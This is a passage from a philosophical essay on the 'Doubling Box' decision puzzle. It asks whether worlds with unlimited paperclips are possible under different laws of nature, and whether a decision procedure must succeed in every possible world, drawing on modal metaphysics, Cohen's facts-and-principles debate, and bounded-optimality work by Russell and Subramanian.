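Both can be right. Suppose the walker with the umbrella sees rain through the window. The day could have been dry, but that is no reason for her to plan for a dry day. Similarly, a world with unlimited paperclips may be metaphysically possible even if people who know enough physics can be sure they don't live in one.

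Once we separate the two senses, the remaining dispute is whether a decision procedure should do well in worlds that could have existed but that its user knows are not actual. Nisan's claim doesn't settle this, but it matters to Mitchell_Porter's test. If a world with unlimited paperclips is metaphysically impossible, a procedure can fail there and still work in all possible worlds.

Nisan argues that a world with unlimited paperclips is possible because the speed of light could have been different. Someone could accept the premise and still reject the conclusion.

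### What it would mean for light to have a different speed

Since 1983, the metre has been defined as the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The speed of light in a vacuum is therefore exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, and no experiment could give another number. This may seem to imply that light couldn't have had a different speed.

It doesn't follow, as an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans helps to show. Suppose we use the name "Julius" for whoever in fact invented the zip. We then know without research that Julius, if he exists, invented the zip, but he could have gone into sales instead. Similarly, "metre" names a particular length, the one light actually covers in that fraction of a second, and the definition doesn't prevent light from having covered a greater length.

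The definition does draw attention to a different problem, which is that a speed has a number only relative to a choice of units. Rulers and clocks consist of atoms, whose behaviour also depends on the constants of physics. If all of these changed in step with light, every measurement would give the same result as before, and it would be hard to say what had changed. Physicists therefore prefer to ask about *dimensionless constants*, which are pure numbers and have the same value in any units. One is the *fine-structure constant* α, about 1/137, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. As Tahko (2015), in *The Modal Status of Laws*, explains, it combines the speed of light with the elementary charge, the Planck constant and the electric constant:

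α = *e*²/(4πε₀ħ*c*).

Suppose light were twice as fast. If the other constants in the formula for the fine-structure constant, α, stayed the same, α would halve, to about 1/274. But one of those constants, the electric constant ε₀, equals 1/(μ₀*c*²), where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. If μ₀ stayed the same instead of ε₀, α would double, to about 1/69. And if ε₀ halved, α wouldn't change at all. So "a world where light is twice as fast" could describe several worlds with different chemistry, or one where electromagnetism is as strong as it is here.

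Paperclips might not last in some of these worlds. Tahko cites an estimate by the physicist John Barrow that 1/α must lie between 85 and 180, or protons would decay too quickly. Both 274 and 69 are outside that range, so if the estimate is right, a world with faster light might have no lasting paperclips. The estimate depends on unconfirmed theories about how the forces of nature unify.

Physicists can also describe what is special about light without using any units. Einstein's physics has a maximum speed, the same for every observer, that limits which events can affect others, while Newton's physics has no maximum speed. Nisan's premise is therefore clearer as a claim about the structure of spacetime (that there could have been no maximum speed) or about constants such as α (that they could have had other values).

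### Whether the laws of nature could have been different

*Contingentists* think the laws of nature could have been different, and *necessitarians* disagree. Kimpton-Nye (2021) writes in *Laws of Nature* that contingentism "probably deserves the status of orthodoxy", although a great many philosophers now reject it.

The disagreement starts with what a law is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two generalisations: no sphere of solid gold is a mile across, and no sphere of solid uranium is either. The absence of giant gold spheres seems accidental, since nobody has collected that much gold. But a mile-wide sphere of uranium would far exceed the critical mass and explode, so its absence looks like a consequence of the laws.

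David Lewis thought that the laws of nature are the generalisations in the best summary of everything that happens, meaning the one that best combines simplicity and information. Quantum theory may well belong in that summary, and together with facts about uranium it excludes the uranium sphere. Adding a statement about gold spheres would complicate the summary and convey little. For Lewis the laws depend on what happens, so they would have been different if enough events had been different. For example, in a world where many things overtook light, the best summary wouldn't include the speed of light as a limit.

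David Armstrong thought that a law must be more than a summary. He took it to be a relation between properties, where having one *necessitates* having the other. This explains why the uranium sphere is no accident. But Armstrong held that the relation is contingent, so the same two properties might not have stood in it. Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" didn't explain how it could guarantee anything.

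Necessitarians such as Sydney Shoemaker, Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird start from the nature of properties. Ellis and Lierse (1994), in *Dispositional Essentialism*, credit Shoemaker with the claim that what distinguishes one property from another is what it disposes things to do. Positive charge, for example, disposes things to repel other positive charges. If something didn't behave that way, it wouldn't be positively charged. Shoemaker's main argument is that we learn about an object's properties only through their effects on us, and if a property could have had any effects whatsoever, those effects would be a poor guide to it.

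Bird makes the point with table salt. Salt dissolves in water because of Coulomb's law, which governs the forces between electric charges. Without Coulomb's law, salt would not exist, because the same forces hold its crystals together. So no world contains salt that fails to dissolve in water. Helen Beebee replied that Bird assumes other worlds are orderly. A world could have a gerrymandered law that matches Coulomb's wherever salt's existence depends on it and differs elsewhere. Tahko thinks Beebee is right, and it is hard to see how Bird could exclude such a world without assuming that the laws are necessary.

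#### Schmass and natural necessity

Contingentists often appeal to how easily we can imagine masses that attract each other by a slightly different law of gravity. Necessitarians reply that we are really imagining objects with some other property, which philosophers call "schmass", and that the law of gravity doesn't apply to schmass.

Kit Fine argued that anyone who gives this reply concedes what the contingentist needs. If nothing in our world has schmass, and this is no accident, then it is one of our laws that nothing has schmass. A world with schmass breaks that law, whatever we call its contents.

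Fine also distinguishes *natural necessity*, the necessity of the laws of nature, from metaphysical necessity. Taillard (2023) discusses Fine's example of two billiard balls in *It is conceivable, and hence metaphysically possible*. When one ball hits another, the second must move as a matter of natural necessity. But we can conceive of the second ball staying where it is, and Fine infers that this is metaphysically possible. Necessitarians reject the inference because people could also conceive of gold with 78 protons, which is metaphysically impossible.

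Philosophers disagree about whether natural necessity is a basic kind of necessity, as Fine holds. Leech (2015), in *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality*, defends the idea that something is naturally necessary if it follows logically from the basic truths about natural kinds, properties and relations. *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, a blog post, objects that if natural necessity is basic, it is mysterious why the laws have it. Nisan doesn't need to take a side, because on either account the Doubling Box can be naturally impossible without our having shown that it is metaphysically impossible.

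#### Stronger and weaker necessitarians

Some necessitarians, including Dorothy Edgington and Alastair Wilson, hold that every possible world has the same laws as ours. They can't redescribe the world a contingentist imagines as one with schmass, because they think no such world is possible. If they are right and Einstein's speed limit is a law, it holds in every possible world.

Kimpton-Nye tries to reconcile this strong view with contingentism. He proposes that laws are useful patterns in what happens across all possible worlds. The patterns are necessary, but which of them count as laws depends on the minds and interests of the creatures using them. If we navigated by echolocation, other patterns might have been more useful to us, and the laws would have been different in that sense. This is ingenious, but it doesn't help Nisan. If no possible world has signals faster than light, whether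 anyone regards this as a law makes no difference to the supply of paperclips. Kimpton-Nye adds that his account could also allow worlds with properties unlike ours, and such worlds would be more useful to Nisan.

Tahko takes a middle position, holding that some laws are necessary and others contingent. The philosopher Robert Michels observes that the main theories give all laws the same status. Tahko thinks a law is necessary if it concerns a fundamental natural kind. His example is the Pauli exclusion principle, which stops two electrons in an atom from being in exactly the same state. It holds because of the nature of fermions, the kind of particle that includes electrons. Coulomb's law applies to charged things of every kind, so he considers it contingent. By this test, Einstein's speed limit should be contingent too, because it applies to everything.

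Tahko supports his position with observations of distant galaxies that seemed to show α changing over time. If α can change, he argues, it could presumably have had another value from the start. He acknowledges that scientists still dispute the observations. Marc Lange has pointed out that a changing constant might obey an eternal law that specifies how it changes, and Tahko admits that his own argument isn't conclusive.

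No argument on either side is decisive, but Nisan's premise doesn't require settling most of this debate. Lewis and Armstrong would accept the premise. Many followers of Shoemaker would accept that some possible worlds lack our speed limit, provided we don't describe their contents as mass or charge. Only those who think all possible worlds share our laws must reject the premise completely.

### Why a different speed isn't enough

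If light were a million times faster, the box would last only roughly two months longer. The amount of evenly spread matter within reach after a given time would rise by a factor of 10^18, which is about sixty doublings. Even with no maximum speed at all, the box would run out of matter if the universe contained only finitely many atoms.

A different speed of light isn't necessary either. An infinite universe that is evenly filled with lasting matter and expands without accelerating has no event horizon, so the number of paperclips has no upper limit. If light moved at walking pace (and somehow left atoms as they are), the supply would grow more slowly but still have no limit. An unlimited supply depends on space, matter and time all being unlimited, and on the matter not receding too fast for anyone to reach.

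The phrase "arbitrary magnitude" can also mislead. Perhaps for every number there is a possible world with room for that many paperclips, but each world has its own limit. The box would then have a last worthwhile day in every world. The puzzle requires a single world with no limit, and Mestroyer's original box, with one utilon per paperclip, requires a world where the supply can double every day forever.

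Finally, a world with unlimited paperclips must let them spread out, and Clippy must value them wherever they are. If the box keeps all its one-gram paperclips in one place, they will weigh more than twice as much as the Sun by day 112. No cold ball of iron that heavy can support its own weight, so the pile would collapse, as the commenter who worked out Clippy's requirements feared.

### Candidate worlds

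The infinite universe without acceleration may obey the laws we already know. Einstein's theory of gravity allows both infinite and finite universes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it even allows a universe with no matter. The theory doesn't fix how much matter there is. Whether a universe without acceleration has different laws depends on what dark energy is. If dark energy is a constant of nature, the universe without acceleration has a different constant from ours. If it can fade, the two universes may have the same laws and differ only in their history.

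Our own universe might allow unlimited paperclips. If it is infinite, dark energy fades permanently, as in Tasinato's model, and matter never decays, then there is no limit to how many paperclips someone could eventually make. Each condition is uncertain, and the last is doubtful. But if they all hold, such a world is possible because it is actual, and we don't need a theory of laws to show that. Even then, the supply of paperclips would grow too slowly for Mestroyer's original box.

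The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is another example of unlimited production, under very different laws. A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value* mentions it as a coherent, lawlike reality that people have already modelled. The game is played on an infinite grid of cells, each either live or dead. A cell is live at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is live now and has exactly two. These rules allow a pattern called a glider gun, which sends out a small travelling shape, a *glider*, every 30 steps forever. An agent that valued gliders would have no upper limit on what it could get. But nothing can spread by more than one cell per step, so the number of live cells can't grow faster than the square of time, and daily doubling eventually fails here too.

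A supply of paperclips could double every day, with the speed of light unchanged, if space had a different shape. The earlier limit, which grows with the cube of time, applies only if space is flat. In negatively curved space, which spreads out from every point like the frills of a lettuce leaf, the volume within a given distance eventually grows exponentially with that distance. If the radius of curvature were less than about 2.9 light-days, the volume that light could reach would at least double every day. But according to Einstein's equations, a space this curved that stayed the same size would need negative energy density, so it probably isn't compatible with known physics.

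Mitchell_Porter's network of replicating baby universes works in a similar way. It starts with one universe, and every universe produces a copy of itself each day, joined to it by a *wormhole*, a short tunnel between distant places. After *n* days there are 2ⁿ universes. If each holds one paperclip, the total doubles every day and no universe becomes crowded. The most remote universe is *n* wormholes away. If each wormhole takes an hour to cross, an owner who stops on day 1,000 can hear from every universe within about six weeks, without anything travelling faster than light within any universe.

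Nobody knows whether the actual laws of physics allow this. General relativity has solutions that contain wormholes, but keeping one open long enough to cross would require negative energy, and physicists don't know whether enough of it can exist. Baby universes are also speculative. A commenter in the same discussion cites Lee Smolin's hypothesis of *cosmological natural selection*, in which black holes produce new universes, and argues that our choices could have infinite effects if we could influence how many form. But a universe inside a black hole can't send anything back to its parent. Clippy could never collect or count the paperclips there, and would gain from them only if it valued paperclips it will never see. Mitchell_Porter's scenario includes wormholes to solve this problem.

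### Whether they would be paperclips

A necessitarian might object that worlds with sufficiently different physical laws contain no paperclips. Paperclips are made of steel, which is mostly iron, and iron depends on the properties of electrons and protons. If those properties could not have had different causal roles, such a world has no iron, and so no steel. Its inhabitants might fasten documents with something that looks like a paperclip, but on this view it would not be one.

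The objection isn't very convincing even about paperclips. Some are plastic, and what makes them all paperclips seems to be that they hold paper together. The necessitarian could say that the paper isn't paper either. If the objection succeeds and Clippy values only real paperclips, a box full of schmaperclips is worthless to it, and it has no reason to wait. But another agent might value schmaperclips, and it would face the same problem of when to stop.

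The decision problem requires only an agent and an endless series of options, each better for that agent than the one before. The options don't have to involve paperclips. The agent doesn't have to be made of electrons either, because anything that can follow a decision procedure can use it.

Lange (2004) makes a point against essentialism in *Scientific Essentialism, Laws of Nature, and Counterfactual Conditionals* that also applies here. If having a certain mass is essential to protons, this explains why any proton would have that mass, but not why atomic nuclei would still have contained protons if things had been slightly different. Claims about essences limit how we may describe other worlds, but they don't tell us which worlds there are.

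The objection is more serious from someone who thinks that all possible worlds share our laws, because then schmaperclips are impossible too. *Fine-Tuned of Necessity?* (2018) explores the further idea that the constants of nature are necessary. If the density of dark energy is one of these constants, even the infinite universe without acceleration is impossible. Defenders of the box would then have to hope that dark energy isn't constant, or that the actual laws allow something like Mitchell_Porter's wormholes.

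If no possible world contains the box, it is harder to say what the owner would get by waiting. On the usual account, "if the box had kept doubling, the owner would have been rich" is true if the owner is rich in the possible worlds most like ours where the box keeps doubling. If there are no such worlds, the sentence is true by default, but so is "if the box had kept doubling, the owner would have been poor". Some philosophers use impossible worlds, in the strict sense, to tell such sentences apart.

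An agent can still face the decision in a weaker sense. Necessitarians agree that we discover the laws of nature by experiment, so an agent with little evidence can't rule out a world whose laws differ from ours, just as people once couldn't rule out that gold had 78 protons. If someone offers such an agent the box, it has to decide how long to wait, even if the world it is imagining could never have existed.

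## Whether a decision procedure must work in every possible world

Mitchell_Porter thought that cases like the Doubling Box test whether decision procedures work in all possible worlds, but didn't explain what follows if a procedure fails. The natural way to complete the thought is this argument:

1. A correct principle of rational choice holds for every possible agent.
2. Some possible agent faces the Doubling Box.
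3. The principle under test gives that agent a bad answer.
4. So the principle is incorrect.

Suppose a wine improves for ten years and then slowly turns to vinegar. A good rule for its owner is to wait as long as the wine will be better next year than it is now. Anyone who follows this rule opens the bottle at its best. But anyone who applies the same rule to the Doubling Box, day by day, never opens the box and gets nothing. If all three premises are true, the waiting rule is incorrect, even if it always works for wine.

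### Whether correct principles depend on facts

One commenter on *The Doubling Box* thought the puzzle revealed no inconsistency that could arise in real life, because they had never encountered an infinite decision tree and didn't expect to. This amounts to rejecting the claim that a correct principle must hold for every possible agent. Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about justice.

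John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), let his principles depend on general facts about psychology and economics. He wrote that conceptions of justice must be justified "by the conditions of our life as we know it or not at all". David Miller argues similarly in *Political Philosophy for Earthlings* (2008) that principles of justice are meant for human beings in roughly the circumstances we know. He does not count it as an objection that these principles would make little sense for creatures who live very differently.

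Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that not every principle can depend on facts. One of his examples is the principle that we should keep our promises. Suppose someone accepts it because people can't carry out their projects unless others keep promises to them. We can ask why that fact supports keeping promises, and the obvious answer is that we should help people carry out their projects. This second principle would still hold if people could manage without promises. It might depend on some other fact, perhaps that people are happier when their projects succeed, but then we can ask the same question again. Cohen thought that the questions must eventually end, and can end only at a principle that depends on no facts. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes his conclusion that "every fact-sensitive principle reflects a fact-insensitive principle". Bertram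 (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, calls the basic argument "a really simple one".

The wine drinker's rule depends on the fact that wine eventually stops improving. Cohen's question, applied here, is why that fact supports the rule. Presumably it does because she should try to drink the wine at its best, and if the wine eventually stops improving, she can do that by waiting until it does. The principle that she should get the best she can doesn't depend on any fact about wine.

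However, a principle that depends on no facts needn't apply in every possible world. One example is the principle that *if* nothing improves forever, one should wait as long as things are improving. Someone can accept this principle whether or not anything improves forever, but it doesn't apply to the Doubling Box. A defender of the waiting rule could retreat to this conditional principle and satisfy Cohen without having to think about the box.

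This retreat faces an objection that *How Insensitive*, a critique of Cohen, raises: if certain facts ground a principle, it is trivial to restate this as "if those facts hold, then the principle holds", and the restatement explains nothing. The conditional about waiting has the same fault, because it leaves out why it matters that improvements end. It matters because waiting then leads to the best available outcome, but adding this explanation brings back the principle that one should get the best one can. That principle also applies to the box, which is a problem because no outcome there is the best.

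Another critic, Mandle (2003), denies in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism* that Rawls ever held the view Cohen attacks. *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* defends the *constructivists*, who think that principles of justice are correct because of the procedure by which suitably placed people would arrive at them. It argues that Cohen's thesis concerns the logical structure of principles, whereas constructivists ask how to justify them. A decision theorist could say something similar. The principle that one should do what best satisfies one's preferences doesn't mention physics, but perhaps we accept it because it has served creatures with our kinds of problems. If so, we have less reason to trust it where those problems are absent, though that isn't a reason to think it false there.

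Miller's approach seems stronger for justice than for choice. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that if nature supplied everyone with whatever they wanted, nobody would need rules about property, though the rules wouldn't be mistaken. The Doubling Box also offers limitless abundance, but its owner still needs principles of choice. The owner can have any amount, but receives only the amount in the box on the day they open it, and that amount differs enormously from day to day.

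Some decision theorists reject theories for failing to generalise. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, contrasts the decision theorist, who looks for methods that succeed across possible worlds, with a pharmacist testing medicines, who only has to treat a disease as it actually exists. Greene uses this standard against *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In Newcomb's problem, followers of this theory leave behind a thousand dollars and take only the closed box, where they usually find a million. If the closed box is made transparent, they can see what is in it, so leaving the thousand dollars no longer gives them good news and they take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and almost always leaves the transparent box empty. Greene concludes that the theory's success in the original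 problem doesn't vindicate it. But a reliable predictor needn't break any law of nature, so his example only supports testing theories in unlikely worlds, not in every possible one.

### Whether anyone could face the box

One commenter doubted that anyone could own the box, even if a world with unlimited paperclips is possible. The owner would have to be immortal, and over endless time a mind made of ordinary matter would wear out and lose its memories. The commenter thought that a mind in which nothing decays but thoughts still occur was almost a contradiction in terms, then allowed that there might be a universe without entropy, and admitted to having no idea how to evaluate problems there. That admission seems more reasonable than the charge of contradiction, because minds wear out as a result of physics, not logic.

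The same commenter invented an owner for the box, Boxxy, that avoids most of the other difficulties. Boxxy is an immortal AI that cares only about when it opens the box, and values opening it on any given day twice as much as on the day before. Boxxy needs only endless time and a lasting memory, not paperclips or anything else inside the box.

Derek Parfit thought that impossibility can make a thought experiment irrelevant, depending on the question. In his best-known case about personal identity, a machine records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, calls copying a brain in this way "merely technically impossible", and contrasts it with floating iron, which is "deeply impossible". The Doubling Box is also deeply impossible, because it breaks laws of nature. But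 Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doesn't dismiss every deeply impossible case, and points out that Einstein asked himself what he would see if he could travel beside a beam of light.

One way it might do so is by depriving us of the concepts we need. Parfit agreed with a critic, Grant Gillett, that our concepts may no longer apply if we imagine away too many of the natural facts behind them. W. V. Quine complained that philosophers who ask what "the same person" means in unprecedented circumstances credit words with a force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit replied that he was investigating our beliefs, not our words, and that most of us do have strong beliefs about what would happen to us in the machine.

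The Doubling Box is less exposed to Quine's complaint than the machine is, because 2,048 is clearly more than 1,024, whereas it may be unclear whether the copy on Mars is Parfit. But the example also requires an owner who cares about the difference at every stage, and there may not be one. Clippy and Boxxy care because their inventors stipulated it, but it is doubtful that any human has preferences fine enough to distinguish 2^1000 utilons from 2^1001.

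An agent can also be in a strange world without knowing it. Suppose the box would keep doubling forever, but its owner has excellent evidence that it will run out of matter on day 185, and so opens it on day 184. The owner did badly by the standards of that world, but because of misleading evidence, not a bad decision procedure. Greene compares blaming a decision theory for the effects of false beliefs to expecting a flu treatment to cure people who only think they have flu. He tests idealised theories on agents whose beliefs match the real chances. So the generality argument needs an agent who faces the box and knows how it works.

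### Whether never opening the box is a bad answer

Many of Mestroyer's readers looked for a way around the puzzle. One suggested selling the box to the highest bidder, who would probably be willing to wait longer and could therefore pay more than the seller would get by opening it. Another suggested living off a loan, to be repaid from the box, and leaving the creditors to decide when to open it. A third would wait until the box held enough utilons to buy two more boxes. LessWrong users call this *fighting the hypothetical* and tend to disapprove of it. One commenter congratulated another on writing almost the only comment in the thread that didn't do it.

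Scott Alexander gave the best-known argument against the habit in another LessWrong post, *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009). In his example, a surgeon could save several patients by killing a healthy traveller and using the organs. Someone had told Alexander that this would be wrong because patients often reject organs from random donors. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the surgeon may kill one person to save several. Alexander advises imagining the possible world least convenient for your reply, in this case one where the traveller's organs are a perfect match, and then answering again. For the owner of the box, that is a world with no bidders or lenders, where tokens can't be used to buy boxes.

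Alexander's exercise, which resembles Cohen's series of questions, is a good way to find out someone's real reason. But it doesn't show that a real reason has to hold in every world. The wine drinker can say she waits because wine eventually stops improving. If we ask her to imagine wine that improves forever, she can say she would do something else.

A common complaint about remote cases is that they could be used to refute any theory. Whatever the theory, we can imagine a world where a being tortures everyone who follows it and gives a million dollars to everyone who follows a rival. If one such world is enough to refute a theory, then no theory is correct.

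Greene excludes these cases by requiring a fair test to be *theory-extensional*, which means that what agents get depends on what they do, or are predicted to do, and not on the theory behind it. The torturer's test fails this requirement, but Newcomb's problem meets it because the predictor fills the closed box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons. The Doubling Box also meets it, since anyone who opens it after ten days gets 1,024 utilons, whichever theory they follow, if any.

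We can still invent a world that punishes a particular act. If someone fines people a fortune for carrying umbrellas, a walker who takes one whenever rain is likely will soon be ruined. But if she knows about the fine and calculates expected utilities, she will leave the umbrella at home. An agent can escape most traps of this kind if it knows about them and takes that knowledge into account. An owner of the Doubling Box who follows the waiting rule can't escape this way, because she already knows exactly how the box works and still never opens it.

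#### Intuitions about very large numbers

Ethicists usually rely on intuition to judge that a principle gives a bad answer in a particular case. Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* considers two objections to testing moral principles this way in cases involving ray guns and non-existent creatures. One is that the principles only have to guide us in this world. The other is that our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable.

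There is some evidence that intuitions are unreliable when large numbers are involved. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people give almost the same answer for numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred, they probably can't intuit how much a googol of anything is worth.

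An agent with unbounded utility might value three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10^1000, and so prefer a one-in-a-googol chance of the best outcome to the middle one for certain. Many people find this preference absurd, but that may be because they can't grasp how large 10^1000 is. If the agent really values the best outcome that highly, it isn't obvious what mistake it has made.

The verdict on never opening the Doubling Box doesn't rely on intuition in the same way, because the owner ranks no possible outcome as worse.

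#### What a remote case can teach

*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) describes the usual criticisms in terms social scientists use for experiments. An experiment has *internal validity* if it tests what it is supposed to test, and *external validity* if its results carry over to other settings. The Doubling Box has good internal validity because Mestroyer removed almost everything except the question of when to stop.

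External validity is a harder problem. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* argues that trying to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one is hopeless. The generality argument doesn't require this, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about every case. But someone who concludes from the Doubling Box that utility functions should have a ceiling, and then uses that ceiling to decide between three paperclips and an even chance of ten, is applying a lesson from a remote case to an ordinary one. Ord's complaint that bounded utilities distort finite choices then applies to them.

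So an impossible box can be good evidence against a universal claim even if it is poor evidence for whatever claim replaces it. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) similarly holds that whether a thought experiment is legitimate depends more on the argument it is used in than on the kind of possibility it involves.

### The case for specialised procedures

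Vaniver's "old saw" about real decision-makers was a variation on a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls someone in a chat room who wanted medical advice for a friend. The friend had called an ambulance because of chest pains, and the paramedics had supposedly told him it was nothing and left. This didn't quite fit with what Yudkowsky knew about ambulances, but he found a way to explain it. The friend had in fact made the story up. Yudkowsky concluded that a rationalist's strength is "your ability to be more confused by fiction than by reality".

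Beliefs involve a trade-off between possible worlds because probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 percent chance can't give a dry day more than 10 percent, and anyone who can explain every outcome equally well has made no prediction. Vaniver applied the idea to choices, but it isn't obvious that choices face a similar constraint. An agent can take an umbrella in a world where it rains and leave it at home in a world where it doesn't, and do well in both.

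#### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, come closest to showing that success in some worlds requires failure in others. They concern algorithms that search for a good solution by inspecting candidates one at a time, never the same one twice. Suppose each of three drawers either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens any two drawers will find at least one coin in six of the eight, even if the choice of the second drawer depends on what was in the first. A searcher who always starts with the top drawer does better than average if people tend to keep coins there, and worse if they don't. Wolpert and Macready proved more generally that all search algorithms perform equally well when we average over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, giving each assignment equal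 weight.

This supports Vaniver up to a point. A searcher that does better than average in some worlds must do worse in others. But the theorems don't show that those others include any particular strange world, such as one where the Doubling Box works. In the great majority of the assignments being averaged, the scores are random, so nothing the searcher has seen helps it predict what comes next. A method could do badly in those random worlds and well in every world with orderly laws. The theorems also measure search only by the number of candidates inspected, leaving out the time the searcher spends deciding where to look.

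#### Bounded optimality

If we count the time spent thinking, Vaniver has a better argument. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that perfect rationality makes demands on AI systems that no real machine can satisfy. They ask instead which program a given machine should run. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility that machine *M* achieves in environment *E* by running program *l*. A program *l*\* is *bounded optimal* if

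*V*(*l*\*, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) for every program *l* that *M* can run.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a mail-sorting machine. It has limited time to read each letter, so a slow program that rarely misreads an address may do worse than a fast one that makes more mistakes.

Whether a program is bounded optimal depends on its environment. If a machine sorts only mail addressed within Britain, time spent considering whether a letter is for Brazil can't improve its results and may make them worse. Similarly, a program that is bounded optimal in our world may fail in a world with different physics, and its designers would be wrong to treat that failure as a defect if fixing it made the program slower in our world.

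Sometimes a procedure can be made general with little loss. Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that remain close to optimal whatever the deadline is. The basic method is to run a series of attempts, each allowed twice as long as the one before, and to use the latest finished attempt when time runs out. With attempts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, a deadline just before 15 seconds interrupts the last attempt, so the machine must use the result of the 4-second one. It has wasted nearly three quarters of its time, which is close to the worst case. A machine about four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline in advance.

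People use specialised rules too. Thomas Schelling described a game in which two players in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. According to Greene, the two answers are equivalent in game theory, so players should choose at random, which wins half the time. Real players do much better, because a large majority say heads. If nine in ten do, saying heads wins nine times in ten, but it would win only one time in ten in a world where nine in ten said tails. Choosing at random would still win half the time in that world, but it would be foolish to choose at random in ours for that reason. Admittedly, the rule "say what most people say" would win nine times in ten in both worlds, but only for players who know what most people say, and finding out may take effort.

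#### How unlikely the strange worlds must be

Suppose a specialised method scores 10 in ordinary worlds and 0 in strange ones, and a general method scores 9 in both. If strange worlds have probability *p*, the specialised method has an expected score of 10(1 − *p*), which is higher than the general method's 9 when *p* is below 0.1. If *p* is 0.01, for example, the specialised method's expected score is 9.9.

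A method that checks for signs of strangeness, and switches when it finds them, might beat both. Suppose checking lowers the score by 0.2, to 9.8 in ordinary worlds and 8.8 in strange ones. The method does better than the specialised one if *p* is above about 0.022, and better than the general one if *p* is below 0.8. This seems closer than the old saying to what Yudkowsky had in mind. He regretted explaining away the mismatch he had noticed between a made-up story and his beliefs about ambulances, not the mismatch itself.

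These comparisons assume that strange worlds offer no more than ordinary ones. If the general method still scores 9 in ordinary worlds but *G* in strange ones, the specialised method wins only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *G*). This threshold is 0.1 when *G* = 9, as before, but 0.001 when *G* = 999. In a world where the Doubling Box works, *G* can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed positive probability is low enough to guarantee that the specialised method wins. Vaniver's argument is therefore weakest in the case that prompted it, unless the agent has a bounded utility function or can rule out such worlds altogether.

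#### A measure that includes every computable world

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach to Russell and Subramanian. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all environments that a computer could simulate. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every such environment μ, *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Physical possibility makes no difference to the weights. A world where light has no maximum speed counts for as much as ours if its shortest program is equally short.

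Because simpler environments count for more, the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply, and some agents score higher than others. This requires less generality than the generality argument does, since an agent that fails in one complicated world loses almost none of its score. Under the generality argument, a single failure is enough to rule out a decision procedure.

Even this measure leaves out Mestroyer's original box. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite, so the test could include a box whose contents approach a ceiling but not one that doubles forever. They also ignore how much computation an agent uses, and no computer could run the agent with the highest possible score. Vaniver could reasonably say that such a standard doesn't help in choosing a method for an actual machine.

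### Criteria and procedures

Much of the disagreement disappears if we apply Mitchell_Porter's test to decision criteria and Vaniver's advice to decision procedures. Mitchell_Porter wrote "decision procedures", but the test makes more sense for criteria. Nobody has to carry out a criterion, so making it general doesn't slow anyone down. And if the standard of rational choice depended on the speed of light, we could ask why, as Cohen did about promises, and the answer would probably be a standard that doesn't depend on it. But a procedure has to run on some brain or machine, and adapting it to every possible world may make it worse in its user's world.

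Greene makes the related point that an act has the same results however the agent came to choose it, so the best act is the same for slow and fast thinkers. But the best decision theory for them to use may differ, because some theories take longer to apply.

On this reading, the wine drinker can keep her waiting rule as a procedure, provided she doesn't mistake it for the standard that makes her choice rational. The Doubling Box also reveals a weakness that matters in ordinary cases, which is that the rule compares each date only with the next one. Some wines get worse for a few years before they improve again, and someone who follows the rule will open such a bottle just before it declines and never taste it at its best. The weakness is easier to see in the remote case of the Doubling Box, where an owner who follows the rule loses everything.

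The distinction doesn't help if a criterion fails as well. Suppose the criterion is that a plan is rational if no other available plan would be better. For the Doubling Box, a plan to open it on any given day is worse than a plan to open it a day later, so no plan is rational. We can't excuse this failure as a tradeoff for thinking quickly, because a criterion doesn't involve any thinking.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge rationality primarily by acts or by procedures. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better if we compare acts, but a theory that recommends taking only one does better if we compare decision theories. Greene thinks we should compare theories, even for ideal agents with unlimited time to think. If so, the standard of rationality depends on how well procedures do, and we have to decide which worlds to count and how much weight to give each, which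 is what Mitchell_Porter and Vaniver originally disagreed about.

Russell and Subramanian's proposal raises the same difficulty. If rationality is bounded optimality, a program can be fully rational in our world and useless in others. Their definition is still general in Cohen's sense, since one formula covers every machine and every environment. But to apply it, a designer has to specify the environment, and one who doesn't know which laws of physics are true has to do so by assigning probabilities to several possibilities. The formula works with any probabilities the designer chooses, including zero for worlds where the box keeps doubling.

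## Deliberating about options that the laws of nature exclude

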